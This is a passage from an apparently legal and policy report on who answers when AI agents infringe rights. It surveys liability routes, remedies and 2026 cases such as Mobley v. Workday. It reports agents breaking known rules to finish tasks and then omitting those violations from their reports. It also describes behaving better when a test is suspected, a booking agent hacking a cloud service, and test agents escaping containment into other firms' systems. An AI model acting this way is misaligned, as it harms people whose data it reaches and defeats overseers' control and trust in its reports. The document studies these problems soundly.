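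*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 newer open models longer jobs in simulated workplaces, with colleagues, chat messages and internal documents. In each of 97 scenarios, a user hands over a task and leaves, and the agent can finish it only by breaking a rule. For example, it might have to send out the records of study participants who had withdrawn their consent. The researchers' code checked the logs to see whether the agent had touched anything it should have left alone, so the agent could not improve its score by writing a reassuring final report.

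The researchers varied where the rule appeared. They also ran each task with and without persistence, meaning instructions to keep going until the job was done and up to six automatic reminders. The average share of runs in which an agent broke the rule was:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

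Individual models varied widely around the averages. With persistence, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

In 98.3% of the document violations with persistence, the rule had appeared in the agent's results before the agent first used a work tool. An AI judge examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Its usual reason for going ahead was the user's goal. Many agents then left the violation out of their final reports.

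This is the best evidence that a model that answers questions about rights correctly may still violate them when it acts. Stating a rule correctly is all that a question requires, but following the rule can make a task harder to complete. According to *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), evaluations of agents generally measure whether they complete the task. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) argues that agents therefore learn to pursue visible success and neglect compliance that nobody measures.

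The rules in Unfinished-Bench are workplace rules, only some of which protect human rights. The researchers also gave the agent no way to ask for help, so it could comply only by leaving the task unfinished. Most office work offers more ways to comply, so violation rates there should be lower. But Lee and colleagues mention a recent incident in which agents trained to be persistent used prohibited methods on tasks they could not solve.

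Human rights law is normally outside the user's instruction to an agent, where it is less effective than it would be as part of that instruction. The letting company would therefore do better to write "do not use names" into the task than to rely on its equality policy. Simply pasting a statute into the prompt may not work, judging by Gemini's result in EU-Agent-Bench. A likely reason is that a statute, unlike a plain instruction, leaves the agent to work out what it must do.

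The result closest to a human rights violation concerns privacy. Lee and colleagues sorted their scenarios into seven kinds of risk, including sending out data that had to stay inside the organisation. Without persistence, agents broke documented rules against this more often than rules on any other risk. Persistence raised the rate by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

All 12 models were open, so the leading commercial models may do better or worse. An agent that followed every written rule might still rank tenants by surname if no rule mentioned names. Even an agent with an error rate of only 1% would mishandle 4,000 of the 400,000 applications in the earlier example.

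### When the model suspects a test

All these figures come from tests, and the earlier objection about performative compliance gives reason to doubt that models behave the same way at work.

Suppose the letting agent sorts applicants by surname in 10% of batches when it does not recognise a test, and in 1% when it does. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, less than a fifth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

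If a model suspects it is being tested and behaves well, it may have done so because of the suspicion, or it may have behaved well anyway. Its written reasoning can help if it mentions the suspicion, but the lack of any mention is little evidence that the model suspected nothing. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, since few models would have a reason to look worse in a test than they are.

The letting company can reduce the problem by mixing its invented test applications into the real queue. The agent would then have much less to distinguish them by, and the company would be testing the system it actually uses, with its own instructions and the current model. A tenants' group could do the same from outside, though it would need enough applications to rule out chance.

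## Who answers when an agent infringes a right that no one told it to infringe?

When a private company's AI agent breaks a rule that nobody told it to break, the injured person has to connect the agent's act to someone the law can hold liable. The rules on state responsibility do not apply between private parties, so she must rely on private law. She can treat the act as the company's own, hold the company liable for the agent as an employer is liable for its staff, prove that someone was careless, or prove that the product was defective.

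The most recent official survey of these routes is *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued in May 2026. It reports the views of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and businesses, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most of them thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. They were less sure who should bear the loss when everyone has taken proper precautions and the agent still causes harm in an unexpected way. Contracts can settle this between a developer and a deployer, but an outsider such as a rejected rental applicant generally cannot enforce them.

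### The agent's act as the company's own

On this route, the claimant must show that the company used the agent to do what she complains of and had a duty not to do it. She does not have to explain why the agent behaved as it did. According to IMDA, laws that prohibit an outcome still apply to companies that act through AI agents.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, stated on another page of the site, allowed no such refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a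 claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found the airline responsible for what the chatbot told customers, because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Because Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal also had to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Treating the chatbot's statements as Air Canada's own therefore did not make the airline liable for every error.

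This route is harder when the law requires knowledge or intent. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical fault. The exchange wanted to cancel them, which it could do if the other side had known of the mistake. Because the trading software followed fixed rules, the majority asked what its programmer had known when writing it, and found no knowledge of the mistake. A dissenting judge favored asking what a reasonable trader would have thought of the trades.

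IMDA considers it unsettled whether the majority's approach suits AI agents, which can make choices that no programmer or user contemplated. If that approach applies to them, a company could escape any rule that depends on intent by pointing out that nobody intended the particular act. Rules against discriminatory effects avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

### Vicarious liability

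Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant must prove that the worker committed a wrong, was an employee, and was acting within the scope of the job. O'Keefe pointed out that software without duties cannot commit a wrong, so the same kind of claim about an AI agent fails at the first step unless the law gives the agent duties or treats it as having them.

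If the law did either, it would usually be easier to prove that an act fell within the scope of the job for an AI agent than for a person. American law generally excludes from that scope an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, and employees have private motives. An AI agent that breaks a rule has often done so to finish its task. The letting agent, for example, ranked applicants to fill the company's flats.

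### Why agency law fits badly

The law of agency deals with people who act for others, so its name suggests that it was made for AI agents. The usual American statement of it is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law. Cheng-chi Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, sets out its four requirements:

- The principal shows that it agrees to the relationship.
- The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
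- The agent is subject to the principal's control.
- The agent also agrees, or performs the service requested.

An AI agent can work on a company's behalf and under its control, but it has no legal capacity to agree to anything. The Restatement's commentary says a computer program cannot be an agent and is an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

Agency law also assumes that the agent can be sued. A human agent who commits a wrong is personally liable for it, even when the principal is liable too, so the victim often has two possible defendants. If the agent is software, the victim has at most one. IMDA's group looked at agency law only briefly before turning to contract and negligence.

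### Mobley v. Workday

Agency law works better when the "agent" is the company that supplies the software. American employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so a vendor that takes over part of the hiring process may be directly liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening platform. All of them turned him down, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

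The main ruling so far is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and, as the law firm Seyfarth explains in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), rejected the theory that Workday was an "employment agency". But she allowed claims of disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Its software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The judge saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished delegating this work to software from delegating it to a person.

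Cheng-chi Chang argues that employers can have enough control over Workday for it to be their agent, even though they cannot inspect its decision rules. The law, in Chang's view, requires a right of control, which employers need not exercise constantly. They can switch off features, override results, audit the vendor or end the contract. This argument is persuasive for a vendor whose product scores candidates, but Chang would not extend it to one that merely supplies a database.

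The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally let older applicants across the country join the age discrimination claim. On 22 June 2026, she ruled that Workday must face claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside California. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also allowed a claim that the software screened people out based on "proxy indicators" of disability, such as employment gaps.

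On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class actions that could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled the features and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

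No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings show only that a vendor may be liable if it did. In Connecticut, a state law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Negligence

A claimant can sue a developer, a deployer or a user for negligence. She must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position. She must also prove that this failure caused her loss and that the loss was not too remote.

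IMDA's group tested these requirements on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent that can operate a computer. She stores her card details with a cloud provider and tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The cloud service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack high-impact and would normally have asked Alice, but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

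Every element of the claim causes trouble here:

- **Duty:** the company that sold the agent had no dealings with the other customers, and courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to the whole world.
- **Breach:** the developer may have trained the model properly and the seller may have tested it properly. Alice gave a sensible instruction, and expecting her to watch the agent all night would defeat the purpose of having one.
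- **Causation:** the agent's behaviour came from its training, the seller's design and Alice's request together. Its written reasoning suggests that a better instruction would have made no difference, but such reasoning is not always a faithful record.
- **Remoteness:** hacking is an extreme thing for a booking assistant to do, so a court might find that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

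The law usually requires only that the *type* of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, which weakens the last point. In IMDA's example, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent may cause financial loss. Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so those who build and use them accept that risk. Tests in which agents broke written rules to finish their work support this view. But a general awareness that something may go wrong would not satisfy a court that requires a defined type of harm.

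Foreseeability is the easiest element for the letting applicants to prove, since biased selection is a well-known fault. Causation is much harder. Of 100 applicants with foreign names, 88 got no viewing. At the rate for other applicants, 70 of the 100 would have got none anyway, so the ranking made the difference for about 18 of the 88, or 20%. A court normally requires a probability above 50%. An applicant could strengthen her case by showing, for instance, that she earned more than most of the people invited. Even then, negligence law mainly compensates for injury, damaged property and some financial losses, and a missed viewing is none of these.

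Discrimination law can avoid this obstacle by treating the unfair competition as the harm. In her 2025 order, Judge Lin relied on the allegation that applicants had to "compete on unequal footing". All 100 applicants in the letting case also had to compete on unequal footing.

### Defective products

Under product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she need not prove carelessness. IMDA notes that Singapore's rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI, while a new EU directive covers defective AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026. American product liability has traditionally concerned physical goods.

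An agent's autonomy makes "defect" hard to define. People buy agents because the agents find their own methods, so a surprising method is not in itself a defect. A claimant would have to show that the agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect, perhaps by comparing it with similar products. An AI agent that sorts rental applicants by surname might well fail that comparison. But product liability typically covers injury and damage to property, so unequal treatment would usually fall outside it even if the defect were obvious.

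Some members of IMDA's group saw a closer model in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from 1868 about a reservoir that burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. The rule from that case makes landowners liable without fault when something dangerous escapes from their land. Others were wary of classing AI agents with dangerous things. Liability without fault would spare victims from having to trace an error through training, design and use, but it would treat a developer that tested its agent thoroughly like one that did not. Supporters replied that even the careful developer released the agent knowing that it was unpredictable.

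### Which agent did it?

All of this assumes the claimant knows whose agent harmed her. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an AI app improve a slow home internet connection. The app makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. A group of small, free models looks for nearby access points. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small models no longer exist. The log lists a copy that nobody will admit to running, and each remaining system reports that it kept to the user's instructions.

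A court might face two separate tasks here. "Thin" identification connects an act to a human principal, and every claim against a person or company depends on it. "Thick" identification separates one AI agent from another by its goals, so that a court can sanction the agent that did the harm. "Punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good," according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post that summarises the argument.

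Thick identification matters only if the law imposes sanctions on agents themselves. In the letting case, a court doesn't need to count the copies, because they all worked for one company. Thin identification becomes difficult when agents with different principals work together, as when the letting agent buys a report from a data broker's agent, which got it from a third agent. Missing records are only part of the problem. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an agent has a reason to make its acts hard to trace, and that starting a new copy is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

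### Operational agency

Once the people behind an agent are known, the claimant may still have to prove that one of them was at fault. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using the agent's own features as evidence. They do not want to make AI a legal person. A court would examine three features, each standing in for something it would normally look for in a human being:

| Feature of the agent | What it is evidence of | What a court might ask in the letting case |
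|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | Did someone set the agent to fill flats fast, with no other limits? |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | Did it predict tenants' behaviour from data that revealed their origin? |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Did anyone build in a bias check or block other websites? |

The court would then work out how the developer, the deployer, the user and any other agents affected the result, and divide responsibility accordingly. To show why this is needed, Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several others, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was too general to show any intention to copy.

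The evidence about safety architecture is the most useful, because people decide which safeguards to build. Inferring a developer's intent from an agent's behavior is riskier, because the agent may pursue a goal by a method the developer never considered. A court could then blame someone for a plan that only the software had made. The proposal also depends on the company's records, which the applicant would first have to obtain.

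### Is there a true responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it. When a machine learns from experience, its maker or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". Matthias concluded that nobody then has enough control to be responsible, so society must either stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap. Mukherjee and Chang think the gap grows when several agents work together. IMDA accepts that existing law may leave nobody liable if an agent causes an unforeseeable type of harm.

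Sceptics reply that people decide to build the machine, release it and give it work. The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no such gap, because responsibility takes several forms and people can still answer for what they set in motion. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties "among *human beings*" when robots cause injuries.

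The two sides are partly discussing different questions, blame and compensation. Matthias's argument is strong against blaming someone for an act they could not predict, but much weaker against making them pay for the harm. The law has long held employers and manufacturers liable for harm they did not control, so lawmakers and courts can prevent a gap in compensation.

Blame still matters for human rights. In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap" that arises because people want to see a wrongdoer punished and a robot is not a suitable target. A rejected applicant who receives a cheque may still want to know who wronged her, and it may be that no one in particular did. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List tentatively defends the possibility that some AI systems could bear responsibility themselves, as companies do.

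Arbel and colleagues have a different objection to relying only on human liability. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, they write, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, since the employee was best placed to prevent the killings. They therefore want the law to give AI agents incentives of their own. The comparison holds only if agents would respond to such incentives as an employee does. A deployer can also retrain, restrict or replace an agent far more easily than an employer can change a person, so pressure on the deployer should achieve more than pressure on Walmart.

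### The routes in the letting case

Suppose again that the letting company bought its agent from a developer. A rejected applicant's prospects depend heavily on the route she chooses:

| Route | Against the letting company | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own act | Strong, where the law forbids discriminatory effects | Possible, if the developer took over part of the selection |
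| Vicarious liability | Weak, because the software commits no legal wrong | Weak, for the same reason |
| Negligence | Weak on causation and type of loss | Weaker still, since it had no dealings with her |
| Defective product | Unlikely, as the company only used the product | Weak, because the loss is not an injury or damage to property |

An argument by the letting company that the ranking was the agent's idea should fail for the same reason as Air Canada's, since the company let the agent decide whom to invite. The developer's position resembles Workday's. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, a federal court in Massachusetts refused in 2023 to dismiss housing discrimination claims against a company that scored rental applicants, and the company later settled for about $2.3 million. If the developer sold only a general-purpose model, a claim against it would be much harder to make. IMDA's working notes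 suggest that laws on outcomes such as discrimination may not fit a developer whose model has thousands of other uses.

So in the letting case, the agent's autonomy does not prevent attribution, at least of the ranking. Attribution would be less certain if the applicants had to prove intent, or if no statute prohibited the result and they could rely only on negligence.

### An agent with no identifiable principal

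Suppose someone opens an account under a false name, pays for computing power in advance and tells an agent to make money from information about tenants. The agent collects personal data, writes reports on applicants and sells them to landlords. It uses the income to keep renting its server. In one report, the agent wrongly writes that a woman was evicted for not paying rent, and she is turned down for three flats.

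She may have a claim against a landlord who relied on the report, but only for that landlord's own decision. The collection of her data and the false report cannot be attributed to any known company or to an employer. The seller of the model could argue that the agent did what its user asked and was not defective.

That leaves negligence claims against the businesses that keep the agent running. A hosting company that knows nothing about the agent probably owes the victim no duty to monitor it, but the company is more likely to be liable if she complains and it does nothing. The model's developer is in a similar position if the agent reaches the model through the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access. If the user downloaded a freely available model, the developer cannot stop the agent.

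Whether a duty-bearer remains depends on what happened to the user. If he is alive and hiding, he still owes the duties, and the woman has to find him. If he has died and nobody has taken over the agent, its later acts may fall into an attribution gap, where an agent infringes a right but the act cannot be legally assigned to any duty-bearer. The hosting company can end the harm in minutes by switching off the server, but she can only ask it to do so unless a court or statute requires it.

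## What remedy can a person obtain after an agent infringes their rights?

A person who can name a liable company must still obtain a remedy from it. A remedy might stop the infringement, undo it, compensate for harm that cannot be undone, or make a repetition less likely. An AI agent can do very little of this by itself, and each body that oversees companies deals with only some of the harm an agent can do. An enforcement gap exists when someone owes a duty but no body can compel performance or provide a remedy.

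### The agent as defendant

Suppose a legislature allowed people to sue AI agents, and a rejected applicant won a case against the AI letting agent. The defendant would own nothing, might not respond to punishment and could run as thousands of copies. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), the American legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey asked what the usual remedies would achieve against a machine.

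An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a court can fine or imprison people who disobey. Lemley and Casey thought it would be hard to give such an order to a robot, because someone has to translate it into code and a machine that learns may learn the wrong thing. They describe engineers who trained a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, the engineers switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned to fly out of the circle when it was far from the centre, because it would then be carried back in.

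Agents can now read a judgment in ordinary language, so translation is less of an obstacle, but they may still not follow an order they understand. Agents in Unfinished-Bench followed rules most reliably when the user's own instruction contained them, so an injunction would work best as part of the letting agent's instructions. Only the company can put it there, so the court might as well address the order to the company, whose directors have reason to fear contempt proceedings.

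Damages would fall on whoever owned the agent or had agreed to pay its debts. Lemley and Casey point out that punishing an owner who did nothing wrong may make little sense, though the payment would still compensate the victim. An agent designed to minimise costs might also treat damages as another expense. If one rejected applicant in a thousand sued and won €3,000, as the woman in the German estate agent case did, discrimination would cost an average of €3 per rejection, and the agent would keep ranking people by surname if doing so saved more than that.

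The threat of deletion deters an agent only if the agent has some stake in continuing to run. Deletion can protect future applicants if the operator removes every copy and does not install a replacement that ranks people in the same way. The developer loses its investment, and customers who were using the agent harmlessly lose access to it. The US Federal Trade Commission already uses deletion as a remedy against companies. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face recognition models the company had built with users' pictures. The commission did not need to decide whether the models had broken any duty.

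Deletion makes more sense for an agent that nobody controls. According to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, three Harvard researchers compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law, under which owners were responsible for dangerous dogs but people killed wolves. The untraceable agent that sold false tenant reports would be like a wolf. Deleting it would prevent more false reports but would not compensate the woman it described as evicted, who lost three flats.

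### Complaints and claims in late 2026

Victims therefore have to pursue people and companies. In Europe there are several ways to do so, and each leaves something out:

| Route | What a victim can get | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Her data, its deletion, a regulator's order, compensation from a court | Harm that does not involve her personal data |
| Discrimination law | Compensation, an order to stop | Privacy, and unequal treatment on grounds the law does not list |
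| AI Act, Article 85 | An authority takes her complaint into account | Compensation for any right |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a decision | Any change to the decision, and all private lettings |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data | Privacy and equality |
| OECD National Contact Point | Mediation, a public statement | A binding remedy for any right |

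Data protection law is the most useful of these for finding out what happened. Under the GDPR, a company that collects someone's data from other sources must normally tell her within a month. She can ask for a copy of the data and its source, complain to a regulator free of charge, and sue. Article 22 also restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the letting company could not avoid Article 22 just by having an employee send the invitations that the agent recommended.

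Compensation is harder to get, because the CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a claimant must prove that the breach caused her some damage, although the damage need not be serious. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and new rules on automated decisions took effect there on 5 February 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The rules permit more of these decisions than before, as long as the person can contest the result and have a human reconsider it.

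Discrimination law fits the ranking better. But in housing, the EU requires protection only against discrimination based on ethnic origin and sex, and leaves religion, disability, age and sexual orientation to national law. An applicant whom the agent rejected because of an old forum post about her health might have a claim in one member state but not in another.

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises AI products, but does not give them a right to compensation. The letting company would have broken few of the Act's rules, since choosing private tenants is not a high-risk use. An applicant could argue that judging tenants on information from unrelated parts of their lives is "social scoring", which Article 5 bans. But the ban covers evaluations over a period of time, so it may not apply to a single ranking.

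Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The city housing office might have to give this explanation, but the letting company would not. The right may be of little use until the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

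For software marketed after 9 December 2026, the new Product Liability Directive helps claimants prove their case, because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. But under the directive's preamble, discrimination and privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who developed a medically recognised psychological illness might have a claim, but one who only missed a viewing would not.

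About fifty governments have National Contact Points, offices that hear complaints against multinational companies under the OECD's guidelines on responsible business. A complainant does not need a lawyer, and the 2023 edition of the guidelines covers technology. But these offices can only mediate and publish their views. When the British office found in 2014 that the surveillance company Gamma International had acted inconsistently with the guidelines, it could recommend changes but not order them. A letting company that operates in one city would probably fall outside the scheme.

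### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned to make some of these claims easier. In September 2022, it proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims over any kind of damage that national law recognised. One of the Commission's examples was discrimination by AI in recruitment. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the system did, which is often the hardest thing for a claimant to prove.

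In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so that October. Opponents thought that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive made another law unnecessary. Axel Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty. Voss had the better argument on human rights, because neither law provides compensation for discrimination or a loss of privacy.

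Even so, the directive would have done little for the letting applicants. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. For other systems, a court could presume causation only if it found causation excessively difficult to prove. The applicants would also have had to show that the company was at fault, which discrimination law often does not require.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had entered other companies' systems after mistakenly getting internet access during tests, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic's model had reached three organisations.

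These incidents affected individuals as well as companies. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. California's attorney general says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). A person who read those records without permission would plainly have interfered with the employees' privacy.

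The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), responded by making enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's own AI Security Institute. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had already written in January that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. It collected evidence on agents until 20 November, which will inform guidance and a statutory code on automated decisions (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

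In Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters, the Data Protection Commission announced on 4 December that it had recently been in contact about agents with several companies for which it is the lead authority under the GDPR (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

The European Commission judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*) reported that it was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the money would not go to the people whose data the agents reached.

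California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

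The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution of improperly obtained money or property, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000, though courts can also count violations by the number of people misled. None of these remedies would compensate an employee whose address an agent read.

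Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, had already sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law, mainly to stop the company's agents from hacking again. The suit relies on a 2026 state law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face, the best-known victim, did not publicly pursue OpenAI but worked with it on repairs, as a Chinese legal commentary published by Huxiu noted in September.

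### Does the research exemption apply?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence under Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system into service or on the market. The Irish lawyer Barry Scannell says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. He considers it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as a company putting it into service.

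Küsters, of the think tank cep, writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only models already on the market. He calls this gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason for some law to cover escapes, but it does not show that the Act does. Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, but neither company planned to test its agents on outsiders.

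The Commission would have a stronger case if the company was already using the model internally when it escaped. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that internal deployment can bring a system within the Act. If it wasn't in internal use, the Act's wording favours the companies, though no court has yet ruled on it.

The exemption applies only to the AI Act. Article 2(8) requires research to comply with other EU law, so the GDPR still covers personal data that an agent obtains during a test. The companies could argue that they never decided to collect anyone's records and so were not the controllers of that data. The ICO's statements suggest that it would be unlikely to accept this argument. An employee could also complain that her employer had not secured her records, but the complaint would be against another victim of the intrusion.

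### Proof, jurisdiction and cost

The company that ran an agent usually holds the evidence about what the agent did. California's attorney general could issue subpoenas, yet the state complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A private claimant normally has to sue before she can demand such evidence.

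EU discrimination law partly compensates for this. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the CJEU held that an employer whose pay system nobody could understand had to show that the system was fair if women earned less on average. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn who had been hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. Both rulings would help the letting applicants if they already have some evidence.

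Jurisdiction is rarely a problem if the letting company is local, but the developer may be on another continent. The GDPR can apply to foreign companies, and a claimant can sue under it in the country where she lives, but she may struggle to collect the money. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the internet. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

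Small claims may also not be worth bringing. Suppose an applicant could win €3,000 and would have to pay €2,000 in costs if she lost. With a 60% chance of winning, she would gain 0.6 × €3,000 − 0.4 × €2,000 = €1,000 on average. Below a 40% chance, she should expect to lose money, even before counting her time. The GDPR lets a non-profit body complain or sue on her behalf, which removes much of the risk if she can find one willing to take the case.

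### The letting applicant's path

Suppose an applicant in an EU country sends in her form and hears nothing. She has no reason to suspect discrimination, because 70 of every 100 applicants with familiar names get no viewing either, or to think that software made the decision. The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI covers systems that interact with them directly, and this agent only read her form. The GDPR does require the letting company to tell her that it collected her data from other websites, but the company may not know that the agent did so. Most victims would never seek a remedy, because they cannot complain about a notice they do not know they should have received.

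If she does become suspicious, perhaps because a friend with a different surname got a viewing, she can ask the company for her data. It has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex, and by then somebody else has probably moved into the flat. The reply should include the personal data the agent gathered and, if the decision was automated, an explanation of how the agent reached it. If the company kept no record of the agent's steps, it can give only a poor explanation.

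Her own data will cover only one of the 200 applications that reveal the discrimination, in which 12% of applicants with foreign names and 30% of those with familiar names got a viewing. She could send in invented applications under two names, as the woman in the German case did, but five under each name would prove little. At those rates, the foreign name would get no viewing and the familiar name at least one about 44% of the time. If both names had a 21% chance of a viewing per application, the same result would still occur about 21% of the time. She would need many more applications, and the company might notice them.

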